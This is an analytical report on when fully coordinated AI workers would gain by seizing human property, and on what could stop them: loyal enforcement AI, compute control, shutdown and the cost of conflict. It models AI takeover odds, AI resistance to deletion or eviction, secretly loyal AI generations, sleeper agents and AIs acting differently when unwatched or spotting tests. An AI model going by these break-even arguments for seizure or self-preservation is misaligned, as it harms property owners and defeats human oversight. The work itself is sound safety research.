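# What could restrain fully coordinated AI workers: loyal enforcement AI, human control of compute, shutdown and the cost of conflict

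## AI workers who can act as one, and the restraints that remain

An AI worker is an AI system that does paid or assigned work and that its operator can copy, pause and delete. Economists have asked for decades what would happen to wages and ownership if such workers could do nearly every job. One common answer is that AI workers would produce almost everything and earn little more than their upkeep, while humans would live on income from property. The workers might then expropriate that property, which means taking it from its owners without consent or compensation.

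The worry is older than modern AI. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would happen if "uploads", software copies of human brains, refused to repay their loans and grabbed other people's capital by force. Salib and Goldstein (2026) used game theory to argue that, under today's law, humans and AIs would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the fight would badly harm both sides. The risk depends heavily on whether the AI workers could act together. Human workers rarely manage to, for reasons that may not apply to workers that are copies of one another.

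### Wages at running cost, income from property

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who neither likes nor dislikes the idea of having copies of herself. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if it could earn enough to make its life worth living. She keeps accepting such offers until the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to the lowest she would accept. If even a few lawyers reason this way, the wage for all contract lawyers falls to roughly the minimum that the most willing lawyer would accept, and a large fraction of them are then copies of that lawyer.

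With AI workers, whoever controls the software decides whether to copy it, so nobody has to find a willing lawyer. The owner adds copies as long as each one earns more than its computing costs. Hanson later told Gizmodo that the resulting wage would be the sum of the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive competitors into that line of work. If training costs a billion dollars and the owner runs ten million copies, training adds a one-time cost of a hundred dollars per copy, and almost everything else is the hardware bill. This is a subsistence wage, since it only just covers the computing cost of running the worker. A developer with no rival could hold back copies and charge more, but the surplus would go to the developer.

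*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models human pay in an economy where AI can do every kind of work given enough compute (chips and the data centers that house them), and compute keeps growing. An hour of human work is then worth at most the compute needed to do the same work. Human pay grows more slowly than the economy, and its share of total income falls toward zero. Restrepo puts a human brain at perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, which gives about 10^28 for eight billion brains at the high end, compared with a long-run estimate of up to 10^54 for machines.

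People need not become poorer in absolute terms. Restrepo finds that total wages stay at or above their old level if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that human wages could well fall too low to live on, because land and energy are also scarce and investment cannot expand them. In either case, people who own enough property can live without wages.

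Most of the income would go to property owners. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, puts capital's historical share of income in developed countries at between 20 and 40 percent. Tools have needed people to use them, and a third hammer adds little for someone who has two. Robots that need no operator would stay useful as their numbers grew, so capital's share would rise toward 100 percent. Humans would own that capital at the start, and if the law held, they would keep it while doing little or no work. But many people own little or no capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and as of 2022 about 42 percent held no stocks. The owners whom an AI workforce would have to dispossess might therefore be a fairly small group.

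### Why human workers seldom revolt together

Mancur Olson in 1965, and Tullock in *The paradox of revolution* (1971), gave the standard reason to doubt that even a huge workforce on subsistence pay would revolt against a small class of owners who do not work. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) sets out the argument simply.

Let V be what one person gains if the revolt succeeds, and C the cost that this person expects from taking part, such as injury or prison. The revolt may win easily, with probability p₁. The two sides may be so evenly matched that one more rebel decides the outcome, with probability p₂. Otherwise the regime wins easily. Somebody who joins can expect (p₁ + p₂)V − C. Somebody who stays at home still enjoys the new regime if others bring it about, and can expect p₁V. The net benefit of joining is the difference:

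p₂V − C

In a large population p₂ is tiny. If the gain is worth ten years' pay and one person has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, the expected benefit of joining is a hundred-thousandth of a year's pay. That is little more than a minute of work, too little to justify risking prison. Everyone shares the gain from a successful revolt while each rebel bears the risk alone, so each waits for the others. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

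Revolutions do happen, and Courtois and colleagues treat the argument as valid reasoning that history contradicts. Still, there is some evidence that people partly behave as the argument predicts. In *Protests as strategic games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment during Hong Kong's antiauthoritarian movement. They asked people whether they planned to join an upcoming protest and how many others they expected to attend. The day before the protest, they told a random subset what other people actually planned to do. Raising someone's estimate of the turnout made them less likely to go, and lowering it made them more likely to. We would expect this from free riding when people think their side already has a fair chance, although a protest is very different from an armed uprising.

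Where people have overcome the problem, organization seems to have mattered more than misery, so low pay alone is a poor predictor of revolt. Courtois and colleagues recount Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, where peasants in two central provinces rose against the French during a famine in 1930 and 1931. A worse famine at the turn of the century had killed thirty thousand people in the same area without widespread protest. By 1930, more than three hundred Communists were working there, and they had the means to coordinate the peasants and reward those who joined. Jon Elster objected that such accounts don't explain why the first organizers took the same risks with nobody to reward them.

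Copies of one AI might not need organizers. The sum p₂V − C is negative because each person counts only a private gain. If a million copies want the same thing, and each counts a gain to any of them as its own, V is a million times larger, and the same one-in-a-million chance makes joining worth the full ten years' pay. C also shrinks, because a worker with a safe backup loses only what it has learned since the backup. Hanson expected competition to favor uploads who regard that loss as not much worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. This argument depends on the copies sharing aims, since copies of a selfish mind would each prefer that another copy take the risk.

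### Shulman's argument about copied minds

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explained how groups of copies could come to share aims. He defines a superorganism as a group of related copies who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The paper is about emulations, or uploads, but Shulman made the same argument for intelligent software in general in a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

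Shulman began with the commercial reason for wanting such workers. An employer can save a worker's state when it is most alert, start a copy from that state whenever a short job comes in, and delete the copy when the job is done. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Both practices work only with workers who accept deletion, because one who cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

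An employer can also test whether AI workers are trustworthy in a way that no employer or general can test human recruits. Every copy made from the same saved state starts with the same motives and loyalties. The employer can therefore examine some copies at length, through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software, and apply the findings to any number of further copies.

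The findings would go out of date if copies changed their values as they gained different experience. Shulman's remedy is for each copy to agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, before its values can drift. This produces a workforce of any size with stable, identical motives, which could solve collective problems without courts or police to enforce promises among its members.

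Competition then spreads the pattern. Once wages have fallen to the price of hardware, a lineage that is even modestly more productive can outbid the others for machines, and workers who insist on their own survival can no longer afford to keep running. A country that bans the practice risks falling behind one that allows it. Shulman also mentions two other advantages, police forces of saved copies and a willingness to accept losses in war that self-interested individuals would refuse.

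The argument requires some minds to be willing to live this way, which was a hurdle for human emulations. Shulman pointed to a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. The hurdle is lower for AI systems. Developers already run many copies of a language model from one set of stored weights (the numbers that training produces), and a new session ordinarily starts from those weights. Luisa Rodriguez quotes the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who says this could leave about ten minds deciding almost everything, if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. He assumes that copies count as one mind, which is the point in dispute. Long-term memory and retraining for particular customers both make copies differ from one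 another.

Under Shulman's procedure, the employer chooses which saved state to copy, and would choose one that had passed its loyalty tests. The procedure therefore does not by itself produce a hostile workforce. The danger is that the tests could miss a fault, which every copy would then share.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepted that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubted that shared values are the way to get them. Parties often coordinate well despite having different values, and can still coordinate badly when their values are identical.

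Hanson's evidence is that larger systems, in nature and in human institutions, tend to share values less closely. The parts of a single brain have much more closely integrated values than the members of a species, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. If common values were easy to maintain at any size, one would expect large systems to have more of them. Hanson suspects that values are hard to separate from the rest of a large mind. As the mind's parts adapt to different local conditions, their values shift too, and finding and correcting every divergence could take a lot of work.

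Returning each worker to one saved state avoids that expense but has another drawback. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. An employer who insists on one version must use the copy that is best on average, which may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so Hanson thinks that selecting hard for even more loyalty would probably weaken other traits, such as mental agility.

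Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman describes. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to have its life end when it can no longer support itself. Groups of copies would need enforceable property rights anyway to protect themselves from other groups, and extending those rights to dealings within a group would take little extra effort. Hanson concedes that workers copied from one intensively trained original would share values more easily and so coordinate "a bit better", but he sees no reason for this to produce much more unity at larger scales.

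On the economics of ordinary work Hanson has the better of the exchange, I would say only where courts exist to enforce the bargain.

Conspirators who plot to seize property cannot sue one another for failing to take part. Alongside higher productivity, Shulman had listed the ability of superorganisms to coordinate where formal legal methods are unavailable, such as in political action. Contracts may therefore remove much of the commercial pressure to build united groups, but they could not replace shared aims in a revolt. Hanson's points about scale and adaptation apply to a revolt as much as to a business.

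### The hard case and the four restraints

Full coordination is the state in which AI workers choose and carry out a joint plan as if they were one agent. The rest of this report assumes it because it is the hard case. Full coordination removes two protections for humans, the free-rider problem among AIs and each AI's fear of becoming the next victim. Hanson observed in 1994 that short people do not kill all the tall people partly because the blond people might be next. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* defends human property on the same basis, arguing that AIs that expropriated humans would each have to wonder who came next. Assadi accepts that AIs with no coordination problems would not have this reason to respect property.

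Copies of an AI may not keep common aims once they have separate memories and tasks, and Hanson doubts that unity would extend far beyond a single group of copies. Assadi doubts that different AIs would act together, since private information and the difficulty of making binding promises divide even rational parties. If coordination improves gradually, humans may see the danger growing while they can still respond. Daniel Filan (2026), who interviewed Assadi for the podcast *AXRP*, thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every major technique of coordination, so coordination could still improve suddenly. Assadi replied that Amazon coordinates far better than an ice cream seller but does not seize his stock.

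A restraint is anything that makes a joint seizure of human property impossible, unlikely to succeed or not worth its cost. One that holds against a united workforce will usually hold against a divided one, though threats of damage may be an exception, since a small faction can start a war whose costs fall mostly on others. Four restraints remain in the hard case:

- Enforcement AI, meaning AI systems that do police, military or security work against lawbreaking by other AI systems, could defend human property if it stayed loyal to humans.
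- Human control of compute and electricity could deny the workers the machines and power on which they run.
- Shutdown mechanisms, which range from revoking a system's accounts to cutting its electricity, could stop the workers before or during a seizure.
- The cost of conflict could make even a successful seizure a bad bargain, if the fighting destroyed enough of what the workers wanted or needed.

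To be credible, each restraint must work, its holders must be willing to use it, and the workers must believe both. A switch that cuts the power to a data center will not work if the workers can carry on from copies elsewhere. The person at the switch may hesitate if hospitals and banks depend on the same machines. If the workers have never heard of the switch, or think it is a bluff, it can still interrupt a seizure but will not deter one.

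## Working out when a united workforce would gain by seizing human property

AI workers who act as one agent can keep working, or they can try to take human property and risk losing everything. Which option is better for them depends on what they have in peace, what they could take, how much the conflict would destroy, and how likely they are to win. A single inequality combines these quantities.

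### The break-even chance

Let W be the total value the workers can expect if they stay peaceful. Let G be the value of the human property they could take, and D the damage done in taking it, including wrecked machines, lost output and any loss of trust in property. The attempt succeeds with probability q. Suppose that if it fails, humans delete the workers, leaving them with nothing.

A successful seizure leaves the workers with W + G − D and a failed one with zero, so an attempt is worth q(W + G − D) on average. Peace is worth W. Seizure therefore pays when q(W + G − D) is more than W, or in other words when

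q > W / (W + G − D)

The fraction on the right is the break-even chance, the probability of success above which the workers can expect to gain from a seizure. If D is larger than G, even a seizure that is certain to succeed leaves the workers worse off.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose G is 100 and D is 20. If workers earn a subsistence wage, W might be only 5, and their break-even chance would be 5/85, or about 6 percent. If W were 60, the break-even chance would be 60/140, or about 43 percent.

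Extra damage does little to deter workers who have so little to lose. With W at 5, doubling D to 40 raises the break-even chance only from 6 to 8 percent. Damage alone would raise it to 43 percent only if the conflict destroyed about 93 of the 100.

Enforcement AI, human control of compute and shutdown mechanisms all work mainly by lowering q, while the cost of conflict works through D. Deterrence depends on the workers' own estimate of q, so workers who overrate their chances may start a fight and lose it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) advise against giving AIs broad privacy rights, because privacy would help AIs hide their strength, and two sides find it harder to compromise when they cannot judge each other's strength.

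The free-rider problem makes the calculation very different for a lone worker. Suppose that a million workers share everything equally, that each extra rebel raises q by one in a million, and that humans delete only the rebels if the revolt fails. If q is already 50 percent, joining adds less than a ten-billionth of a unit to a worker's expected gain from victory. The expected loss is about 29,000 times as large, because the worker has a 50 percent chance of losing its five-millionths of a unit, so a selfish worker should stay out. At the same odds, the united workforce would exchange 5 units for an average of 42.5, and the copies in one of Shulman's superorganisms would decide by these group figures.

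### Barriers that share a weakness

Suppose the workers must beat three barriers and have a 30 percent chance of beating each. If the barriers fail independently, q is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. That is below 6 percent, so even workers with a W of 5 do better by staying peaceful.

Now suppose the barriers share one weakness, so that whatever beats one beats them all. Then q is 30 percent, five times the break-even chance, and the workforce would gain by seizing property. This could happen if one company trained the enforcement AI, wrote the software that controls access to the data centers and ran the shutdown system. A single flaw that its tests missed might defeat all three. With a fourth barrier, q would be 0.8 percent if all four were independent, but still 30 percent if all four shared the flaw.

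Linked barriers can even be worse than a single one. If breaking any one barrier exposes the passwords to the other two, the workers need to break only one and have three chances to do it. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, which would tempt even workers with a W of 60.

The workers may not know whether the barriers are linked. Suppose they think there is a 12 percent chance that the barriers share a weakness, and that otherwise the barriers fail independently. Their chance of success is then just over the 6 percent they need. So humans who rely on several barriers to restrain very poor workers would need strong evidence that the barriers are independent, and the workers would need to believe it too.

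### Shulman on workers who face deletion

In November 2008 Carl Shulman wrote a blog post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, about a workforce with almost nothing to lose. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of Hanson's online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about the future of AI. Hanson expected emulations to rent the hardware they ran on and to lose it if they could not pay. Shulman asked how the hardware's owners would evict them.

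Workers on a subsistence wage cannot afford thousands of hours of study, so an investor pays to train one copy and then runs many copies of it. The trained copies take jobs from the untrained ones, then lose those jobs to copies with a newer skill. Most of the population therefore lives at subsistence and expects to fall below it soon.

Shulman imagines a Google server farm that runs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer who specializes in one language. A new language replaces hers, and cheaper copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the new work. The Alices learn that Google will soon evict them, which for them means death. Shulman asks whether they would accept this or use politics and violence to get the capital they need to survive. Many other workers expect the same fate and might join them.

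In Shulman's general argument, investors will fill the economy with the most productive workers and keep most of the wealth those workers create. But the capacity for political or violent action often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership of capital. Shulman concludes that investors will probably lose their property unless they can reliably make workers obey to the point of self-sacrifice, by coercing them or controlling their motives.

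If the Alices care about their own survival, their W is close to zero, and so is their break-even chance, which makes almost any plan worth trying. But workers who care only about their group's aims lose little when they are deleted and replaced by better workers with the same aims. Their W depends on how well peace serves those aims, and need not be close to zero.

Hanson replied in the same debate that poor societies have often accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, mostly without totalitarian rule. Owners might have to promise workers a retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap and slow virtual reality, which would raise W. But he added that cultures that had few revolts without such promises would have a competitive advantage. Competition would then push W back down.

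Hanson also listed cheaper precautions, but full coordination would defeat several of them. Introducing new versions slowly, and using distant machines to house copies that will become obsolete at the same time, hinders only workers who cannot already plan together. Hanson suggested that other copies of the same mind could own the hardware and shut it off, but those copies might be part of the plot. Devices that track and disable hardware would still lower q. Training one line of copies for several jobs would still raise W, since the line could keep working after any one skill became obsolete. Choosing workers that had never revolted in simulations would help only if the workers had not recognized the simulations as tests.

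Shulman accepted that such methods could work, but argued that if owners can make whole lines of workers submit to deletion, a government with a lead in the technology could use an equally obedient workforce to take control of the world. Hanson thought repossessing hardware and checking work histories were far too weak for that. If Shulman is right, methods that protect owners from their workers could leave the owners exposed to whichever humans give the orders.

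### A game in which both sides attack

The Alices are in danger because their skills are out of date. Salib and Goldstein argue that existing law puts any misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers want, in much the same position. The developer owns the AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement that overlaps by 80 percent, so the owner has a strong reason to switch. If the AI resists, police and courts will side with the owner. The company keeps the benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone shares the risk that it fights back.

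Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack is anything that might stop humans from pursuing their goals. Each side aims for permanent victory, because an opponent who recovers could strike back. Each cell lists the payoff to humans first and to AIs second.

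| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore the AIs' dominant strategy, meaning it is better for them whatever humans do. The same reasoning applies to humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

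The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can gain resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

The game also affects how to measure W. The value workers expect from peace depends partly on how they expect humans to treat them, so even a generous wage adds little to W if they expect deletion next month. If they are sure humans will attack no matter what they do, W is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. Salib and Goldstein add that threats of legal punishment would not deter such AIs, because they already expect the worst humans could do to them.

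In an interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib accepted that the dilemma disappears if an AI can win with little enough risk and loss. Such an AI would prefer war even to a peace that humans were certain to keep. The game therefore describes AIs that are strong enough to have some chance of winning but too weak to win without significant risk or loss.

### Rights to contract, own property and sue

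Salib and Goldstein show that giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while letting their owners go on exploiting their work, escapes the dilemma only for some payoffs. With the numbers in the table, humans could transfer 1,500 to the AIs and keep 3,500. The AIs would then get more from obeying than the 1,000 they would get from revolt. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough for both sides, because the AIs need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. The AIs also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because everything they gain from it comes out of the humans' share.

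Salib and Goldstein propose a right to make contracts because trade can make both sides better off. In their first example, a single sale, the buyer and seller each get 3 if both keep their word. If one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If they never trade, each gets 1. Without courts, this is another prisoner's dilemma. If a court makes the cheat compensate the victim and both bear some legal costs, cheating brings only 2, and honest trade becomes the better choice.

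Courts could not enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, since no court would be left to hear the case if one side broke it. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another bargain the next day. AIs would also need the right to own property, or their owners could take the proceeds. They would need the right to sue people who harm them, or humans could get what they wanted by threats. Filan suggested that reputation might be enough to keep repeated small trades honest. Salib thought reputation works best in small, close communities, and that large economies of strangers need legal enforcement.

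A single sale is worth far less than a successful attack, but the parties can trade again, while an attack ends the game. At 3 per round, peaceful trade overtakes the 5,000 from a one-sided attack after 1,667 rounds. This calculation ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones. If each round is worth a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth only 3/r, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 percent. Salib and Goldstein, who leave discounting out, are therefore too optimistic when they say that including it would in general just require more rounds. Parties who trade daily can meet the condition fairly easily, since it allows them a discount of about 20 percent a year. For parties who trade once a year, almost any impatience makes attack more attractive.

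The risk of eviction has the same effect as impatience. An AI that trades daily and has an even chance of being evicted within a year can expect only about 1,600 from peaceful trade. The right to sue might protect it from arbitrary deletion, but not from eviction if it could no longer pay for its hardware.

Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side prefers peace only if it expects the other to keep it, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still dominate the AIs. Bargaining would then require humans to give something up, which would be evidence that they meant to keep the peace.

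### The remedy and the subsistence wage

Salib and Goldstein's remedy works by raising W, so it matters how the two sides divide the gains from trade. Their model gives each side 3 per round. If competition from millions of copies holds workers to a subsistence wage, almost all the gains go to customers and the owners of capital, and the right to sign contracts is worth little to the workers. If the workers' share were 0.1 per round, they would need 50,000 rounds of trade to match the 5,000 from an attack, even without discounting. If their share were zero, trade would never match it unless they valued running for its own sake.

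The same difficulty affects *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum that adds economic ties to Salib and Goldstein's game. With moderate ties, AIs manage supply chains and electricity grids while humans still run the power plants and data centers. The AIs get 3,500 from mutual peace but 4,000 from attacking peaceful humans, so attack remains their dominant strategy. With deeper ties, in which AIs rely on human labor and infrastructure, peace gives them 4,000 and a one-sided attack only 3,000. But in both versions the AIs receive half the gains from peace. If competition cut their share to 200, an attack worth 3,000 would again be more attractive than peace.

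Fully coordinated workers could stop competing for jobs and refuse to work below an agreed wage. With enforceable contracts, they might form a very effective cartel, and W would rise. Owners could respond by training new AIs, if they could keep them from joining the cartel, and legislators could ban the cartel. Salib and Goldstein warn that their remedy could fail if AIs coordinated easily with many copies of themselves, which is partly why they would deny AIs a right to reproduce. Limiting copying might also help by keeping wages above running costs.

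The remedy also requires humans to have something to sell. Humans own the computers at first, but as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, trade in existing resources ends once humans have sold them. After that, human labor would have to remain useful. This is possible even if AIs are better at every job. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a return that the lawyer could finish in half an hour, because the lawyer can earn $500 in that time. In the same way, an AI short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers. If it were short of energy, which humans also need, it would have reason to seize the power supply instead. Restrepo's finding that human pay shrinks toward zero as a share of income suggests that gains from hiring humans could become small compared with G.

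Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. In both cases, though, people could keep what they earned from trading, and a workforce whose wages all go on hardware gains much less from peace.

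Humans could instead pay the workers more than the market requires. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side has a 50 percent chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. Workers who held only 5 percent would need at least another 35 to stay peaceful. Humans would still gain by paying, since they would keep up to 60 percent instead of the 40 they could expect from a war. But the workers would have to believe that the payments would continue, and humans would gain by ending the payments as soon as they thought it safe.

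### Morals, caution and partial seizure

The break-even rule treats theft as a purely financial decision. If training succeeded in making an AI regard theft as forbidden, it would not steal however good the odds, and the rule would not apply. If the AI merely disliked theft, one could subtract the dislike from the value of success. In the example, a dislike worth 80 units would cancel the whole net gain, so seizure would bring no net gain at any q. A weaker dislike would raise the break-even chance without ruling seizure out.

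The break-even chance also depends on the workforce's attitude to risk. The rule assumes that twice as much property is twice as good. That may fit an AI like the one Salib and Goldstein imagine, which wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and can always use more computers. A more cautious workforce might value property by its square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. With G at 100 and D at 20, its break-even chance would be about 24 percent instead of 6 when W is 5, and about 65 percent instead of 43 when W is 60. Cautious workers on subsistence pay would still attempt a seizure if three linked barriers gave them a 30 percent chance.

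Workers could also take a little at a time. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their game because they expect a limited attack to provoke full retaliation, as when an AI kills one chief executive and then faces a much broader coalition of humans. Small thefts of money or computing time might be different, because humans may not notice them or may punish them lightly. Let F be what the workers keep if they fail. The break-even chance becomes

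(W − F) / (W + G − D − F)

Suppose that workers with a W of 5 try to take 10 units and do 1 unit of damage. If they would lose everything by failing, they need a 36 percent chance of success, much more than the 6 percent for a full seizure, because they stand to gain much less. If they would keep 4 units after a failure, they need only a 10 percent chance. They could also try again, and each success would leave them with more resources for the next attempt.

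## Setting up a security force of AI that stays loyal to humans

Enforcement AI protects human property only if it stays loyal to humans. A force strong enough to stop millions of AI workers may also be strong enough to take the property for itself, and it could help the workers just by not intervening. This is the old problem of who guards the guards, and adding a second force to watch the first doesn't solve it, because someone would then have to watch the second.

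A partial solution to the loyalty problem may be enough for deterrence. Suppose a seizure succeeds if and only if the force is disloyal, so the workers' chance of success equals the chance of disloyalty. Workers on a subsistence wage, with a break-even chance of about 6 percent, will refrain from a seizure only if they believe the force is at least 94 percent likely to stay loyal. For workers with a break-even chance of 43 percent, 57 percent is enough. If even a loyal force would lose one fight in twenty, the workers on a subsistence wage have to believe it is 99 percent likely to be loyal.

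People who set up such a force must decide who trains it, whom it obeys, whether to divide it, how to equip it and who may change it.

### Who trains the force

The company that trains the AI workers already has the chips, data and engineers to train AI police, which would probably be about as capable as the workers. But if its tests missed a flaw in the workers, the police could have the same flaw. A different developer might avoid the flaw but produce a weaker model, and even separately trained models may behave alike.

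A government could also train the force itself so that it does not depend on a company. But in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people could use AI to take over a country, the research organization Forethought advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless centralizing is necessary to reduce other risks. The danger of a coup is much higher when one project has no rival.

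In an economy where AI does most of the work, AI workers would also do most of the training, whichever organization held the contract. Forethought describes how a chief executive could exploit this by replacing the staff with obedient AI systems and ordering them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually an army buys one of them. No other human needs to know. Fully coordinated AI workers could do the same without an executive and build a police force secretly loyal to the workers.

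Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the developer's technology is far ahead of the overseers'. It recommends auditing the training data and code as well as the finished model, having several independent groups try to make the model misbehave, and securing the model against tampering, even by senior executives.

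Warning signs might include training data that nobody can account for, code changes that no human approved, or a model that behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. An audit that found no problems would be weak evidence of loyalty if the AI workers had helped to run it.

### Loyalty to a person, an office or the law

A force loyal to one commander is the simplest to direct, because only one person's orders count and the AI workers can't delay it with legal arguments. It would protect the owners from the AI workers but not from the commander, because it removes a limit on the commander's power. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought points out that a ruler with loyal AI systems could do without these people, and could later replace even those who had helped in the coup.

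Humans could instead make the force loyal to an office, such as the presidency. Its loyalty would pass to each new president, so a former president could not keep control of it. But a sitting president might use the force to stay in power illegally, which political scientists call a self-coup. Grewal (2024) explains in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that the danger in a self-coup is an army that is too obedient to a civilian. It would also be unclear whom the force should obey if two people claimed the office.

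A force loyal to the law would refuse illegal orders from anyone. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued for building AI systems this way, which they called law-following AI. Human soldiers already have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and sometimes they do, but an army of AI systems that followed every instruction never would. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when several commanders refused orders and probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

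Designers would still have to decide which laws the force must follow and how sure it must be that an order is illegal before it refuses. If it stopped whenever the law was unclear, AI workers could seize a data center while it waited. But a force that always acted on its own reading of the law would, in effect, have the final say on what the law means. Grewal recommends giving armies a way to refer doubtful orders to a judge. Humans could use such referrals mainly for orders to act against other humans, and decide in advance what the force may do when AI workers break into a facility or steal money.

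Coordinated AI workers could also campaign for a new law that transferred human property to them, and a security force that follows the law might then enforce it. Forethought suggests requiring, at a minimum, that government AI not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this would be hard to assess.

A law-following force might also make human promises more believable. Paying workers above the market rate keeps them peaceful only if they expect the payments to continue. An obedient force would help its commanders stop the payments whenever they liked, but a force that follows the law might refuse to help them break a contract.

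Staged orders could reveal some failures. Testers might send the force a lawful order to disconnect a group of AI workers, which it should obey, and an illegal order to arrest the legislature, which it should refuse. They could then send the same illegal order in the name of a different official. If the force responded differently, it would probably be loyal to a particular official.

### A force that always obeys

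The better a security force obeys its commanders, the more reliably they can use it against the AI workers, but also against everyone else. Forethought argues that there is a risk of a coup whether or not developers learn to give AI the goals they intend. If they succeed, they could align the AI with one person. If they fail without noticing, someone might stage a coup with AI systems that are only pretending to be loyal and might later take power for themselves.

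An ambitious general could therefore be useful to a united workforce. The workers might offer to help the general stage a coup, and the security force would follow the general's orders because it was trained to. The property would then belong to someone who depended on the workers for power.

Shulman said in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that democracies have avoided coups partly because losing parties expect decent treatment and a chance to win later, and partly because many soldiers would not join in. AI forces could suddenly replace those soldiers. Shulman therefore wants the AI systems themselves to be motivated to uphold civilian control. Different political factions would audit the systems together, and a large majority would have to approve their motives.

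Shulman cited Latin American crises in which the president opposed congress, the supreme court took one side or was divided, and the army decided who won. AI forces could be in the same position, so the auditors would have to explore such cases beforehand. He also suggested very fast judicial review and perhaps more frequent elections, since technology could change enormously within one term of office. He admitted that these reforms would meet great resistance.

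Keeping AI out of the security forces would avoid the problem but might leave humans defenseless. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that in a world with thousands or millions of robots per person, relying on an army and police that did not depend on AI would be close to disarmament. He hopes for general disarmament, but any ban would need a way to stop violators.

### What happened when rulers split their armies

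Rulers who distrusted their armies have often created other armed forces to balance them. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. They gave sensitive posts to people tied to the ruler by family, tribe or religion, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

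Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970 and was still ruling in 1999. But we can't tell from three long-lived governments how often these methods work, because the comparison leaves out governments that used them and fell.

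The political scientist Erica De Bruin studied counterbalancing, the use of presidential guards, militarized police and other forces outside military command to offset the army, and she set out to include the failures. She used more than 2,200 documents and other sources to build a record of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army with a separate armed force. But those rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. One explanation is that the army resents the new force.

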